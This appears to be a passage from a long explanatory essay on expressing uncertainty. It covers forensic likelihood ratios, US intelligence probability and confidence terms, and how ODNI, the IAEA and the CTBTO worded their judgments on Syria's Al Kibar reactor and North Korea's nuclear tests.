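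LR = P(evidence | H₁) / P(evidence | H₂)

Suppose a seized pellet contains an unusual impurity. H₁ is that plant A made the pellet, and H₂ is that some other plant did. If 80% of plant A's pellets contain the impurity and 0.8% of other plants' pellets do, the likelihood ratio is 100, which means the laboratory was 100 times as likely to find the impurity if plant A made the pellet as if another plant did.

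This doesn't make it 100 times as probable that plant A made the pellet. To work out that probability, investigators also need the *prior odds*, meaning the odds they would have given before seeing the laboratory's result:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

If there are ten equally plausible plants, the prior odds on plant A are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 100 gives odds of 100 to 9, or a probability of 100/109, about 92%. If there are a thousand equally plausible plants, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and the same evidence gives a probability of 100/1,099, about 9%.

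The second result surprises people, but counting pellets makes it easier to understand. If an analyst tests one pellet from each of the thousand plants, about eight of the 999 pellets from plants other than A will contain the impurity by coincidence, and plant A's pellet probably will too. A pellet with the impurity is therefore much more likely to come from one of the other plants than from plant A.

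The laboratory did the same work in both cases, and only the number of suspects changed. The *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), accordingly advises experts to report how strongly the evidence supports one explanation over another and to leave the probability of the explanations to the court. In its example of a scale for putting ratios into words, ratios from 2 to 10 give "weak support", those up to 100 "moderate support", and those up to 1,000 "moderately strong support". Higher ratios give "strong" and "very strong" support, and those above a million give "extremely strong support".

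These phrases grade the strength of the evidence, unlike the scales intelligence agencies use to grade how probable a conclusion is. "Moderate support" would describe the impurity in both cases above, although plant A was probably the source in one and probably not in the other.

An expert who reports a ratio also has to name the alternative, which would have helped with the two pellets. The particle evidence from pellet B would have a very large ratio for "two different processes" against "one process". The ratio would be about 1 for "two facilities with one process each" against "one facility that ran both processes", because the particles would look the same either way. The expert could therefore call the evidence "conclusive" only for the first comparison.

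### When reference data are thin

The laboratory has to estimate the 0.8% in the example from the pellets it has on file. Suppose it has only 50 pellets from other plants, and none of them contains the impurity. Taken literally, that count means the impurity never occurs elsewhere, so the ratio is infinite and plant A is certainly the source, which no sensible analyst would conclude from 50 pellets.

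A standard correction adds two imaginary pellets to the sample, one with the impurity and one without it. The estimated proportion is then 1/52, or about 1.9%, and the ratio falls to about 42. But the true proportion could easily be higher. If it were 5.8%, a random sample of 50 pellets would still contain no matches one time in twenty, and the ratio would be only about 14. With ten equally plausible plants, the probability that plant A made the pellet is about 82% if the ratio is 42 and about 60% if it is 14. These figures also assume that the 50 pellets are a random sample, but in practice they are whatever pellets the laboratory could obtain.

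Forensic scientists disagree about what an expert should report in this position. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016), in *Dismissal of the illusion of uncertainty in the assessment of a likelihood ratio*, argue for a single number. On their view, the ratio already expresses the expert's uncertainty, so thin data should change its value, and there is no further "true" ratio to put an interval around. An expert with 50 pellets would report about 42. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, reply in effect that another competent expert could make different assumptions and get a different number, so readers should see how much the ratio varies across reasonable assumptions.

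The English Court of Appeal went further in *R v T* (2010), a murder case involving a shoe mark. The expert had multiplied 5 for the pattern of the sole, 10 for its size and 2 for its wear to get a ratio of 100, and described the result to the jury as moderate support. The court objected that the data on how many people owned such shoes were too uncertain for this kind of calculation, and quashed the conviction. Many forensic scientists criticised the ruling. One of their objections, which I think is hard to answer, is that an expert who declines to calculate still has to decide whether the pattern is rare, and the jury then cannot see how the expert decided.

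The range is more useful to a government reader than the single number, provided the laboratory also gives the size of its reference collection. An official who reads "between 14 and 42, from 50 pellets" instead of "42" can see that more reference samples could change the answer.

Nuclear laboratories often have limited data. In *Galaxy Serpent*, Borgardt and Wong describe an exercise in which 18 teams each built a small reference library from data on the spent fuel of three reactors, then judged whether hypothetical seized fuel was consistent with that library. The original data did not include measurement uncertainties, so the organizers had to take them from related publications or use their best judgment.

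About three quarters of the teams finished, and all of those answered correctly. This is encouraging, but "not ours" was the right answer for 13 of the 18 teams, and the seized fuel always came from a reactor in some team's library, which isn't guaranteed in a real smuggling case. According to *Australia's Experience in the ITWG Galaxy Serpent NNFL Table Top Exercise* (2014), the Australian team concluded that the fuel was "unlikely to have originated" from its reactors. This was correct, as the fuel came from a reactor assigned to Canada. Many teams had good enough data to indicate whether the fuel came from their reactors, but found it hard to say how confident they were because they had few reactors, few samples from each and gaps in the measurements.

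Another approach is to report the missing knowledge separately. *Process for estimating likelihood and confidence in post detonation nuclear forensics* (2014), published by Sandia National Laboratories, proposes this for the debris of a nuclear explosion, using measures called *belief* and *plausibility*. Suppose 60% of the weight of the evidence supports a plutonium bomb, 10% counts against it, and the remaining 30% could go either way because nobody has the relevant reference data. Belief in a plutonium bomb is then 60%, and its plausibility is 90%, the share that doesn't count against it. An analyst still has to judge how to divide the weight, and two numbers are harder to put in a headline than one. But if new reference data arrive, the gap between the two numbers narrows, and a reader can see how much of the original doubt came from missing reference data.

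## How intelligence agencies state probability and confidence

American intelligence analysts also make two statements about a major judgment: how probable it is, and how confident they are in the basis for it. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.)

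### The rules in Directive 203

Analysts who express a probability in words must use one of two sets of terms, and each term stands for a range of percentages.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
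| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Some of these bands are so wide that two analysts who both write "likely" may mean 56% and 79%, which is the difference between nearly a coin toss and odds of almost four to one. The bands at the ends are narrower, which makes sense because a 15% chance of an attack is five times a 3% chance and might call for a very different response. Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so an analyst can call an 80% probability either "likely" or "very likely".

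ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets of terms. Readers who see "likely" and "probable" in the same report may assume that the words differ in meaning, so analysts who use both must add a note saying that they mean the same thing.

ODNI's directive has a table of terms for probability but not for confidence. It gives "high confidence" as an example but doesn't define the levels. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of their source material, and on how well they understand the topic. They should explain where the uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what new information would change it.

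An analyst who uses a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a probability. This is a requirement, while the guidance on mixing terms is only advice. A busy reader could easily misread "we have high confidence that a test is likely" as "a test is highly likely", which belongs in a different probability band.

Two technical amendments since 2015 cover analysts' annual training and the official who handles complaints about bias. They do not change the probability scale. In April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the directive, with a notice that all such policies were under review.

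### Very likely on weak evidence, even odds on strong evidence

Probability and confidence can point in different directions, as in these two invented judgments:

- "The courier very likely crossed at the northern border post. We have low confidence in this judgment, because we have no reports about this courier and are relying on the route that most smugglers took last year."
- "There is a roughly even chance that the pellet came from plant A and not plant B. We have high confidence in this judgment, because we have complete records from both plants, and they made identical pellets in equal numbers."

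A single reliable sighting at another crossing could reverse the judgment about the courier. The analysts who examined the pellet know almost everything about the two plants, but nothing they know makes either one the more likely source.

New evidence, which changed the tourist's estimate of train delays far more than the commuter's, can also change the wording of a report. Suppose one customs analyst has inspection results for two of a company's shipments, one of which held contraband, and another has results for 200, 100 of which held contraband. Going by past frequency, both give the next shipment a roughly even chance of holding contraband. If contraband is found in it, the first analyst's frequency rises to 2/3, or about 67%, which moves the judgment into the "likely" band. The second analyst's rises only to 101/201, or about 50.2%, so the wording stays the same.

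Some combinations make no sense, however. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, in a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) released after a freedom-of-information request, give the example of analysts who write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow and that they have low confidence in this. The researchers call the pairing nonsensical. The likelihood ratio helps to explain why. Suppose the chance of an invasion on any given day is one in a thousand, so the prior odds are 1 to 999. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and to get there the analysts need evidence with a ratio of

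LR = 19 / (1/999) ≈ 19,000.

Either their evidence is stronger than they say or 95% is too high. But they could reasonably write "Sylvania almost certainly will not invade Freedonia tomorrow" with low confidence if they knew little about either country, because countries rarely invade each other on any given day. Low confidence can accompany a high probability when the probability comes mostly from a background rate, as it did for the courier.

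### How the rules developed

In 1964 Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, published an essay that tried to give words such as "probable" fixed meanings. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio 2014), a history of the agencies' attempts to express uncertainty, reproduces his table. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12. Some probabilities, such as 15% and 61%, fell between his terms. His scale also differs from today's Directive 203, which calls 85% "highly probable" where Kent called it "probable". A report therefore needs to include its own key, even if its words look familiar.

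Kent called the colleagues who resisted such tables "poets" and those who liked them "mathematicians". The mathematicians got their best chance to use numbers in January 1976, when the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began a trial of percentages. Senior Pentagon officials had complained about phrases like "it is believed", and two successive DIA directors thought that if a weather forecaster could use numbers, an analyst could too. In selected reports, analysts gave each judgment a percentage for its probability and a letter for their confidence in the source material, from A for high to C for low.

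The agency then surveyed 750 readers and received 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages but had "little enthusiasm" for the confidence letters. Because only 17% replied, the survey may mostly reflect the views of people who already cared about the subject. In July 1976 DIA extended the percentages to all major judgments in one of its main series of reports and dropped the letters, ending the first attempt to report probability and confidence side by side after about six months.

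The percentages lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive explanation for their end, but the officials who had pushed for them had left, and some analysts worried that a number made a hunch look more precise than it was. One analyst from the period also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track how often its judgments proved correct. The agency therefore missed one of the main advantages of using numbers, since an agency that records a hundred judgments at 70% can later check whether about seventy came true.

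Confidence levels returned in the early 2000s, mostly without definitions. The National Intelligence University researchers cite the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example. A commission reported in 2005 that the agencies' analysts had not adequately stated the basis for their most critical judgments or the assumptions beneath them. Definitions might therefore have made the estimate's weaknesses easier to spot, though they would not have corrected the bad information behind it.

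In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether analysts properly express uncertainty or confidence. The National Intelligence Council, which produces national estimates, then began printing a page of definitions in its reports, including its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. *High confidence* generally meant that a judgment rested on high-quality information, that the nature of the issue made a solid judgment possible, or both. *Moderate confidence* meant that the information was plausible and credibly sourced but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. *Low confidence* meant that the information was questionable or too fragmentary for solid inferences, or that analysts had significant concerns about the sources. The council added that even a high-confidence judgment might be wrong.

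These definitions are broad. An official who reads "low confidence" can't tell whether the analysts have one informant they distrust or several good reports with gaps between them, and might want to respond differently to each.

They also didn't help when readers misunderstood what a judgment was about, as happened with the Iran estimate. In the transcript *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), an intelligence official complains that the press misrepresented the estimate, and partly blames its "unfortunate choice of words". By his account, Iran had stopped designing a warhead but was still working on missiles and on the material for a bomb. The analysts hadn't planned to publish the estimate, and had written it for expert readers who knew that a weapons programme has all of these parts.

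### The building at Al Kibar

That briefing, on 24 April 2008, was mainly about a building near Al Kibar in eastern Syria that Israel had bombed the previous September. The intelligence officials said they had told the president four things, and they gave a confidence level for each.

The analysts had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor. They had dozens of photographs taken inside and outside it during construction, and had matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to overhead images. The interior photographs showed the vertical tubes for control rods and fuel that this type of reactor needs. After the bombing, Syria demolished what was left, which exposed heavy concrete structures that matched the analysts' model of the building.

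They also had high confidence that North Korea and Syria had cooperated on nuclear matters for about a decade. Staff from Yongbyon had visited Syria several times before construction began in 2001, and one photograph showed the head of Yongbyon's fuel plant with the head of Syria's atomic energy commission.

At the time of the strike, the officials had only medium confidence that North Korea had helped to build this particular reactor. The design resembled the one at Yongbyon, and no other country had built such a reactor in 35 years. But a reporter pointed out that the design, known as Calder Hall, had been available for a long time, and asked whether Syria could have obtained the technology without North Korean help. An official replied by citing the whole body of evidence, but didn't address the design. The officials said that events after the strike had raised their confidence. For example,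 a senior North Korean delegation had visited Syria soon afterwards and met officials from the covert programme.

The fourth claim was that Syria intended the plutonium for weapons, and their confidence in it remained low. They saw no other use for the reactor, because it was ill-suited to research and the site had no power lines to carry electricity away. But they had found no reprocessing plant in the area, which Syria would have needed to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, and had not detected the other parts of a weapons programme.

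Reporters found this confusing, and one asked whether the Americans had told Israel they had low confidence in a weapons purpose. An official explained that a low level was "not more or less sure" and that the levels only showed which claims had a large body of evidence behind them.

He was right that low confidence doesn't mean "probably false", but his explanation goes too far. The missing reprocessing plant was a gap in the evidence, but it was also some evidence against a weapons purpose, because we would expect a state that wanted plutonium for bombs to build or plan one. How much its absence should have lowered the probability depends on how well American agencies could have detected such a plant. The officials never gave a probability for the weapons claim. They said they "believed" it, which could mean 60% or 95%.

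One of them also used loose language, saying they were "certain" that the building was a reactor, although the National Intelligence Council's definitions distinguish high confidence from certainty.

The officials gave these levels only when answering questions, not in their prepared presentation. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), released the same day, also omitted them. In it the administration said it was "convinced" that North Korea had assisted Syria's covert nuclear activities, and had "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. "Covert nuclear activities" covers more than the reactor, so readers of the statement couldn't tell that the evidence for North Korean help in building the reactor was weaker.

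The levels could also mislead when reporters included them. The next day, Democracy Now!'s *Admin Shares Intel on Alleged Syrian Nuke Site* (2008) cited a Washington Post report that American intelligence had only "low confidence" that the site played a role in a Syrian nuclear programme. This wording omitted "weapons" from "nuclear weapons programme". The agencies were surest that the site was nuclear, but a listener would have concluded that they doubted it.

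### The IAEA's "very likely"

Three years later, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA's Director General assessed that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

Directive 203 defines "very likely" as 80–95%, but that is an American definition, and the IAEA report gives neither percentages nor a confidence level. Although "very likely" sounds weaker than the Americans' "high confidence", the wording does not show that the IAEA was less sure, because "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence and "very likely" describes a probability. Readers therefore cannot convert one into the other.

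The IAEA instead described the evidence and let readers judge its strength. The building's dimensions were comparable to those of the Yongbyon reactor, and the site could pump enough river water to cool a reactor of that kind. Inspectors who visited in June 2008 took samples that contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the missiles that destroyed the building, but the agency gave this explanation a low probability because of the particles' shape and distribution. The samples also contained graphite, which this kind of reactor uses, but the graphite particles were too small for analysts to tell whether the material was pure enough for a reactor.

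The agency acknowledged that Syria had cleared the debris and had not cooperated on the matter since that visit. It also used images from member states, evidently including the American photographs, so its agreement with Washington is not fully independent confirmation. But the samples and the inspectors' own observations were new evidence.

The IAEA was more reserved about the other American claims. It recorded North Korean help only as an allegation and didn't address whether the plutonium was for weapons. It said it had too little information to assess three other sites allegedly connected with the building. An American analyst might have offered a low-confidence judgment on these sites. Giving no judgment avoids the sort of confusion that followed the Al Kibar briefing, but it leaves officials to guess.

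In June 2011 the agency's Board had to turn this probability into a yes-or-no decision. It repeated the phrase "very likely" in its resolution (IAEA, 2011) and, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, found that Syria had breached its safeguards agreement. The Director General had already explained, in a footnote to the report, that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance isn't possible and that the agency has to draw "reasonable" inferences. A probability short of certainty can therefore be enough for a formal verdict if the body giving it accepts that standard.

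### The dispute over confidence levels

The National Intelligence University researchers think the agencies should consider refining or replacing confidence levels. They mainly object that the same things determine both probability and confidence. For example, a second reliable source raises the probability of a claim and strengthens the evidence for it, so analysts and readers struggle to say what the confidence level adds. The missing reprocessing plant in Syria likewise affects both.

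They also found that most agencies accepted the three levels but disagreed about the criteria for them. All put the most emphasis on the quality of sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Two agencies with the same evidence could therefore report different levels without disagreeing about the facts. Analysts also appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most products, which would give readers very little information.

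Attempts to clarify the difference between probability and confidence didn't settle the matter. Senior readers complained about sentences that combined the two, and in 2013 a deputy director, Robert Cardillo, issued guidance to separate them. That guidance became the same-sentence rule in 2015. But he described confidence as the "degree of conviction" in a judgment, which many people would take to mean probability. Agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in December 2018.

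Much of this evidence is anecdotal, drawn from internal guidance, readers' comments and arguments on analysts' blogs. The researchers don't measure how often a confidence level misled someone, and they say more study is needed. Experiments on how people interpret these words, covered in a later section, are a better test. Marchio is more positive, writing that the council's page of definitions has served readers well, but he offers no evidence for this.

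The probability bands have critics too. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, published in The Cipher Brief, proposes four bands in place of seven. The former analyst who wrote it has written or edited thousands of assessments, and says that only a tiny percentage used the directive's scale. If this is typical, it is a serious problem, because readers can't rely on a scale that analysts ignore. The article's argument that the current scale demands accuracy to within five points is weaker, since this is roughly true only of the bands at the two ends. The former analyst also recalls debates over "likely" and "very likely", and suggests that it would have been enough for a customer to know that something was "likely, and more than probable". The directive gives "likely" and "probable" the same meaning, so this example rather supports the case for an agreed vocabulary.

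The best defence of confidence levels is that officials need to know how well supported each judgement is, and neither flat statements nor probabilities alone would show them. Without confidence levels, the president would have received four flat statements about Al Kibar, and the weapons purpose would have looked as well supported as the reactor. Probabilities alone would have been an improvement, but a probability of 85% for both claims would not have shown that the reactor claim rested on dozens of photographs and the weapons claim on the lack of any better explanation. The university researchers accept that confidence levels can in theory show such differences. One of their options is to keep the levels, agree on definitions across all the agencies and, before adopting them, put them through a test they could really fail. The researchers doubt this would be enough, because they suspect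 the concept itself is flawed.

They may be right about the concept, but analysts can avoid most of the trouble by always giving the reason for a confidence level. "Low confidence" confused the reporters at the briefing. "We have found no reprocessing plant and no work on a warhead" would have shown them what was missing and what to look for next.

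## How the North Korean tests and a disputed Chinese event were reported

North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. After each test, officials had to say something in public, often before the best evidence had arrived. They could make as many as five separate claims: that something had exploded, that the explosion was nuclear, how powerful it was, what kind of bomb had caused it, and who was responsible. Responsibility was easier to establish than it had been with Libya's uranium, because North Korea announced every test and the tremors came from under its own mountains.

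Statements from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna are especially useful to compare. The CTBTO already runs the treaty's monitoring stations, although the treaty isn't in force, and it leaves the final judgment on any event to its member states.

### Detecting an explosion and showing that it was nuclear

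An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compressional waves that move the ground back and forth along the wave's path. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing stronger shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. Seismologists compare the strength of the two types of wave to tell explosions from earthquakes.

Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*, made this comparison for the six North Korean tests and six aftershocks. Using data from one group of sensors in South Korea, they estimated a probability below 0.004% that any of the aftershocks belonged with the explosions. With only six events of each kind, such a precise figure depends heavily on assumptions about how the ratios vary, but the two groups were clearly separate. Kitov and Rozhkov could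 also compare the aftershocks with known explosions from the same test site, which analysts often cannot do.

Seismic waves can't rule out a large chemical explosion, though. The 2006 blast was equivalent to roughly 500 tons of TNT, and according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US Says North Korean Test Was Nuclear*, North Korea could conceivably have faked it. The United States was then planning a chemical test with 700 tons of explosive, which would fill 28 lorries carrying 25 tons each. Larger tests are harder to fake. Pollack (2009), in *Did North Korea Test a Nuke?*, wrote that if North Korea had hauled 2,000 tons of TNT up a mountain for the second test, "everyone would have noticed". Faking the 2017 test, which was equivalent to about 100,000 tons, would have taken some 4,000 lorries. This argument is good, but it relies on what satellites and spies would have seen, and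 seismology contributes only the size of the blast.

Radioactivity is more direct evidence. If the plug in the test tunnel fails, many kinds of radioactive particles leak out, from which analysts can learn something about the bomb's design. If the plug holds, gases such as xenon may still seep out through cracks in the rock, but analysts can learn much less from them. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so after 55 days only about one atom in 2,000 remains. It can also come from reactors and reprocessing plants, so analysts have to rule those out before they attribute it to a bomb.

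### "Confirms" in 2006 and "probably" in 2009

A week after the first test, ODNI's *Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence* (2006) reported that radioactive debris in air samples "confirms" that North Korea had conducted an underground nuclear explosion. Three weeks after the second test, ODNI's 2009 statement of the same title said only that North Korea had "probably" conducted another. The weaker word caused some surprise because North Korea had announced the test and the explosion was larger than the first.

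ODNI didn't explain its choice. Pollack's guess, which he called an educated one, was that nobody had detected the usual radioactive traces. If he was right, ODNI could have prevented the confusion by adding a sentence such as "We have detected an explosion but no radioactive debris."

The missing debris should not have lowered the probability that the explosion was nuclear by much. Suppose an analyst starts with odds of 99 to 1, or 99%, and believes that half of underground nuclear tests release nothing detectable. A chemical explosion would never release radioactive xenon, so the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is one half. The odds fall to 49.5 to 1, or 98%.

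Readers of ODNI's 2009 and 2013 statements could safely conclude from "probably" only that the agencies thought a nuclear explosion more likely than not and weren't prepared to say "confirms". Directive 203 defines "probable" as 55–80%, but its percentages date from 2015, after both statements. Sherman Kent's older table gave 75% for "probable", but nothing in the statements suggests that ODNI was using it.

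"Probably" also covered two different situations. In 2013, ODNI announced a "seismic event with explosive characteristics" and later the same day called it "probably" nuclear, with little time to collect or analyze air samples (ODNI 2013). In 2009 the agencies had had three weeks. "Probably" could therefore mean in 2013 that the results weren't in yet, while in 2009 it more likely meant that the agencies had looked and found nothing.

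The American position on the later tests has to be pieced together from several sources. The Washington Examiner's *White House disputes North Korea's H-bomb claim* reports the White House's comments of January 2016, and Martinez's *North Korean Test Not Likely a Hydrogen Bomb, US Officials Say* (2016) quotes an unnamed official on the yield. The White House's *Statement by the President on North Korea's Nuclear Test* (2016) gives Barack Obama's response to the September test. For 2017, Yonhap's *N. Korea's H-bomb claim appears true* (2017) reports a teleconference, and The Diplomat's *North Korea's Sixth Test Was a 140 Kiloton 'Advanced Nuclear' Device* (2017) cites unnamed officials.

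| Test | Statement | Verb or hedge | Yield | Evidence named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Oct 2006 | ODNI, 16 Oct 2006 | "confirms" | "less than a kiloton" | radioactive debris in air samples of 11 Oct |
| 25 May 2009 | ODNI, 15 June 2009 | "probably" | "approximately a few kilotons" | none |
| 12 Feb 2013 | ODNI, 12 Feb 2013 | "probably" | "approximately several kilotons" | a seismic event |
| 6 Jan 2016 | White House spokesman, 6 Jan 2016 | "the nuclear test" | single-digit kilotons (unnamed official) | "initial analysis" |
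| 9 Sept 2016 | President Obama, 9 Sept 2016 | "nuclear test" | none | none |
| 3 Sept 2017 | senior official, 7 Sept 2017 | "nothing inconsistent" with a hydrogen bomb | 140 kilotons (unnamed officials) | analysis continuing |

The White House statements of 2016 omit the word "probably", although the public evidence was no better than in 2013, except that seismologists now had three earlier explosions to compare with. According to The Washington Times (2016), American air sampling after the January test was inconclusive. A report by VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, describes the "remarkable similarities" between the January recordings and those from previous tests. These similarities were a reasonable basis for firmer language, but the White House didn't cite them.

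Press reports also dropped the hedge quickly. In 2009 an unnamed American official said there was "strong reason to believe" that North Korea had conducted a nuclear test, but the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military* story read "No doubt of North Korea nuclear test". In 2013 the Defense Department's own news service published *Obama Condemns North Korean Nuclear Test* (Garamone, 2013), which quoted "probably" in one paragraph and in the next called the event North Korea's "third and largest nuclear test".

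### The CTBTO's search for xenon

The CTBTO has followed a stricter rule than the White House, at least at the time of each test. Its staff call an event an explosion on seismic evidence, but they require airborne radioactivity before classifying it as nuclear.

Two weeks after North Korea's 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, registered raised levels of xenon-133. CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* describes how analysts used weather data to trace the gas backwards and found the reading "consistent with a hypothesized release" from the test. Only ten of the forty planned stations for detecting such gases were working at the time.

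By May 2009 there were 22 detectors, some of them close to North Korea. CTBTO's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009) predicted that they would probably detect any gas sooner than in 2006, but they never detected any. In the same press release, the organization's head deplored the test as a serious violation of the norm against testing, and a heading below his statement read "Nuclear character yet to be established". North Korea's own announcement was enough for him to condemn the test, but his staff still needed evidence to establish that it was nuclear.

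After the February 2013 test, the stations found nothing for nearly two months. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) still reported no attributable gas on 12 March. In early April, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon-131m and xenon-133. These two forms of xenon decay at different rates, so analysts could use their ratio to estimate when nuclear fission had occurred. They estimated that it was more than 50 days earlier, which was consistent with the test 55 days before the detection.

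Even so, when CTBTO (2013) announced the result on 23 April, it said only that the gases "could be attributed" to the test. Reactors can also produce these gases, and CTBTO expert Mika Nikkinen said his team was still eliminating other sources. The scientific paper that followed, *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT international monitoring system* (Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues, 2014), describes the detections in its full title as "likely related to" the test.

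In January 2016 the CTBTO issued two different verdicts within a day or so. CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) stated that the event was a man-made explosion, which staff could classify as nuclear only after detecting radioactivity. But Ambassador Cristian Istrate of Romania, who chaired the commission of member states, said in a statement from CTBTO (2016) that the waves were "most likely caused by a nuclear test". He was free to make that judgment because he represented the states. A newspaper reader who saw both verdicts under the CTBTO's name might well have thought the organization was undecided.

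By 11 March 2016 the staff had several radioactive readings that might have come from the test or from something else, and reported them as "not conclusive". This wording is good because readers learn that something turned up and why it didn't settle the question. In September, CTBTO (2016) again wrote "If confirmed as a nuclear test". The stations detected no radioactivity from the much larger explosion a year later, according to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

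| Test | The CTBTO's wording | Radioactivity |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2006 | xenon "consistent with a hypothesized release" | xenon-133 in Canada after two weeks |
| May 2009 | "Nuclear character yet to be established" | none |
| Feb 2013 | xenon that "could be attributed" to the test | xenon-131m and xenon-133 in Japan after 55 days |
| Jan 2016 | "man-made explosion" | readings "not conclusive" |
| Sept 2016 | "If confirmed as a nuclear test" | no detection in the CTBTO's later overview |
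| Sept 2017 | "consistent with a man-made explosion" | none by April 2018 |

The CTBTO's rule is that an explosion "can only be classified as nuclear once" radioactivity is found, and by that rule it had evidence of a nuclear explosion for two of North Korea's six tests. Yet its current overview, *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, refers to all six as "nuclear test explosions" and says that xenon "confirmed" the nuclear nature of the first. Hardly anyone doubts that all six were nuclear, since North Korea announced them all and nobody has offered a believable account of how it could have faked the larger ones. But the CTBTO doesn't explain why it now calls the other four nuclear without having found radioactivity from them, and a reader could wrongly assume that new measurements had come in.

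### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude with an equation of the form

m = a + b log₁₀(Y),

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b depend on the rock and on how the bomb was buried. Physics Today's *Did North Korea conduct a nuclear test?* (2006) gives a version with a = 4.262 and b = 0.973. Rearranged for the yield, it becomes

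Y = 10^((m − 4.262) / 0.973).

The CTBTO measured a magnitude of 4.52 for the 2009 test, which gives a yield of about 1.8 kilotons. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.973), or about 1.6, so the yield could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.0 kilotons. Errors of this size are realistic. After the first test, the US Geological Survey reported a magnitude of 4.2 while a South Korean centre reported 3.58 to 3.7, perhaps partly because they used different scales. The same equation gives 0.2 kilotons for the lowest of these readings and 0.9 kilotons for the highest.

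A wrong assumption about depth adds another error, which doesn't average out with data from more stations. A deeply buried explosion generally produces weaker waves than a shallow one of the same yield. Suppose the 2009 bomb was twice as deep as the analyst assumed, and this reduced the magnitude by 0.2. The true yield would then be 1.6 times the estimate. If the measured magnitude was also 0.2 too low, the true yield would be about 2.6 times the estimate, or 4.7 kilotons.

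In 2018, Yao and colleagues published estimates that were even higher for every test except the first. The table compares their figures, as listed on the web page *North Korea Nuclear Tests*, with results from the simple equation.

| Test | Magnitude | Simple equation | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2006 | 4.1 | 0.7 kt | 0.48 kt |
| May 2009 | 4.52 | 1.8 kt | 7.7 ± 2.0 kt |
| Feb 2013 | 4.9 | 4.5 kt | 13.5 ± 4.1 kt |
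| Jan 2016 | 4.85 | 4.0 kt | 11.4 ± 4.4 kt |
| Sept 2016 | 5.1 | 7.3 kt | 18.0 ± 5.9 kt |
| Sept 2017 | 6.1 | 77 kt | 109.4 ± 48.6 kt |

Much of the difference probably comes from depth and rock. The page lists depths of 490 to 790 metres for the last five tests, which took place under a different mountain from the first. Both methods rank the tests in the same order by size, so analysts could be much more confident that the 2017 explosion was by far the largest than they could be about its yield.

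Russian officials gave higher yield estimates than almost anyone else. In 2006 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, put the first test at 5 to 15 kilotons. The equation gives a magnitude of 4.9 to 5.4 for that yield, but the CTBTO measured 4.1. Another Russian official declared it "100%" certain that the explosion was nuclear, although Russia had detected no radiation. He was right, but Ivanov's estimate was at least ten times the later one.

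In 2009 the Russian defence ministry reported a yield of 10 to 20 kilotons, and American analysts were sceptical because this would have been a major leap for North Korea. The equation supports their doubts, since 10 kilotons would need a magnitude of about 5.2. But if Yao and colleagues are right, the true yield may have been just below the bottom of the Russian range. It's harder to say how accurate ODNI's estimate was, because it's unclear whether "a few kilotons" includes 7.7. A vague phrase is less likely to be proved wrong because it tells the reader less. ODNI could have written "between 2 and 8 kilotons, depending mainly on the depth".

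### The hydrogen-bomb claims

In a hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion sets off nuclear fusion, which can release far more energy. North Korea said it tested one in January 2016 and again in September 2017. Seismic waves show analysts the size of an explosion, or its yield, but little else about the bomb, so most public arguments about these claims were about yield.

The size of a nuclear explosion is weak evidence of the bomb's design. A small explosion may come from a compact bomb that worked or a larger one that failed. Physics Today suggested in 2006 that North Korea's first test was a dud or a fake, while Open Nuclear Network's *Backgrounder* cites an alleged target yield of only a few kilotons, which could indicate a relatively compact device. A large explosion also does not prove that fusion took place, because the United States set off a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons in 1952.

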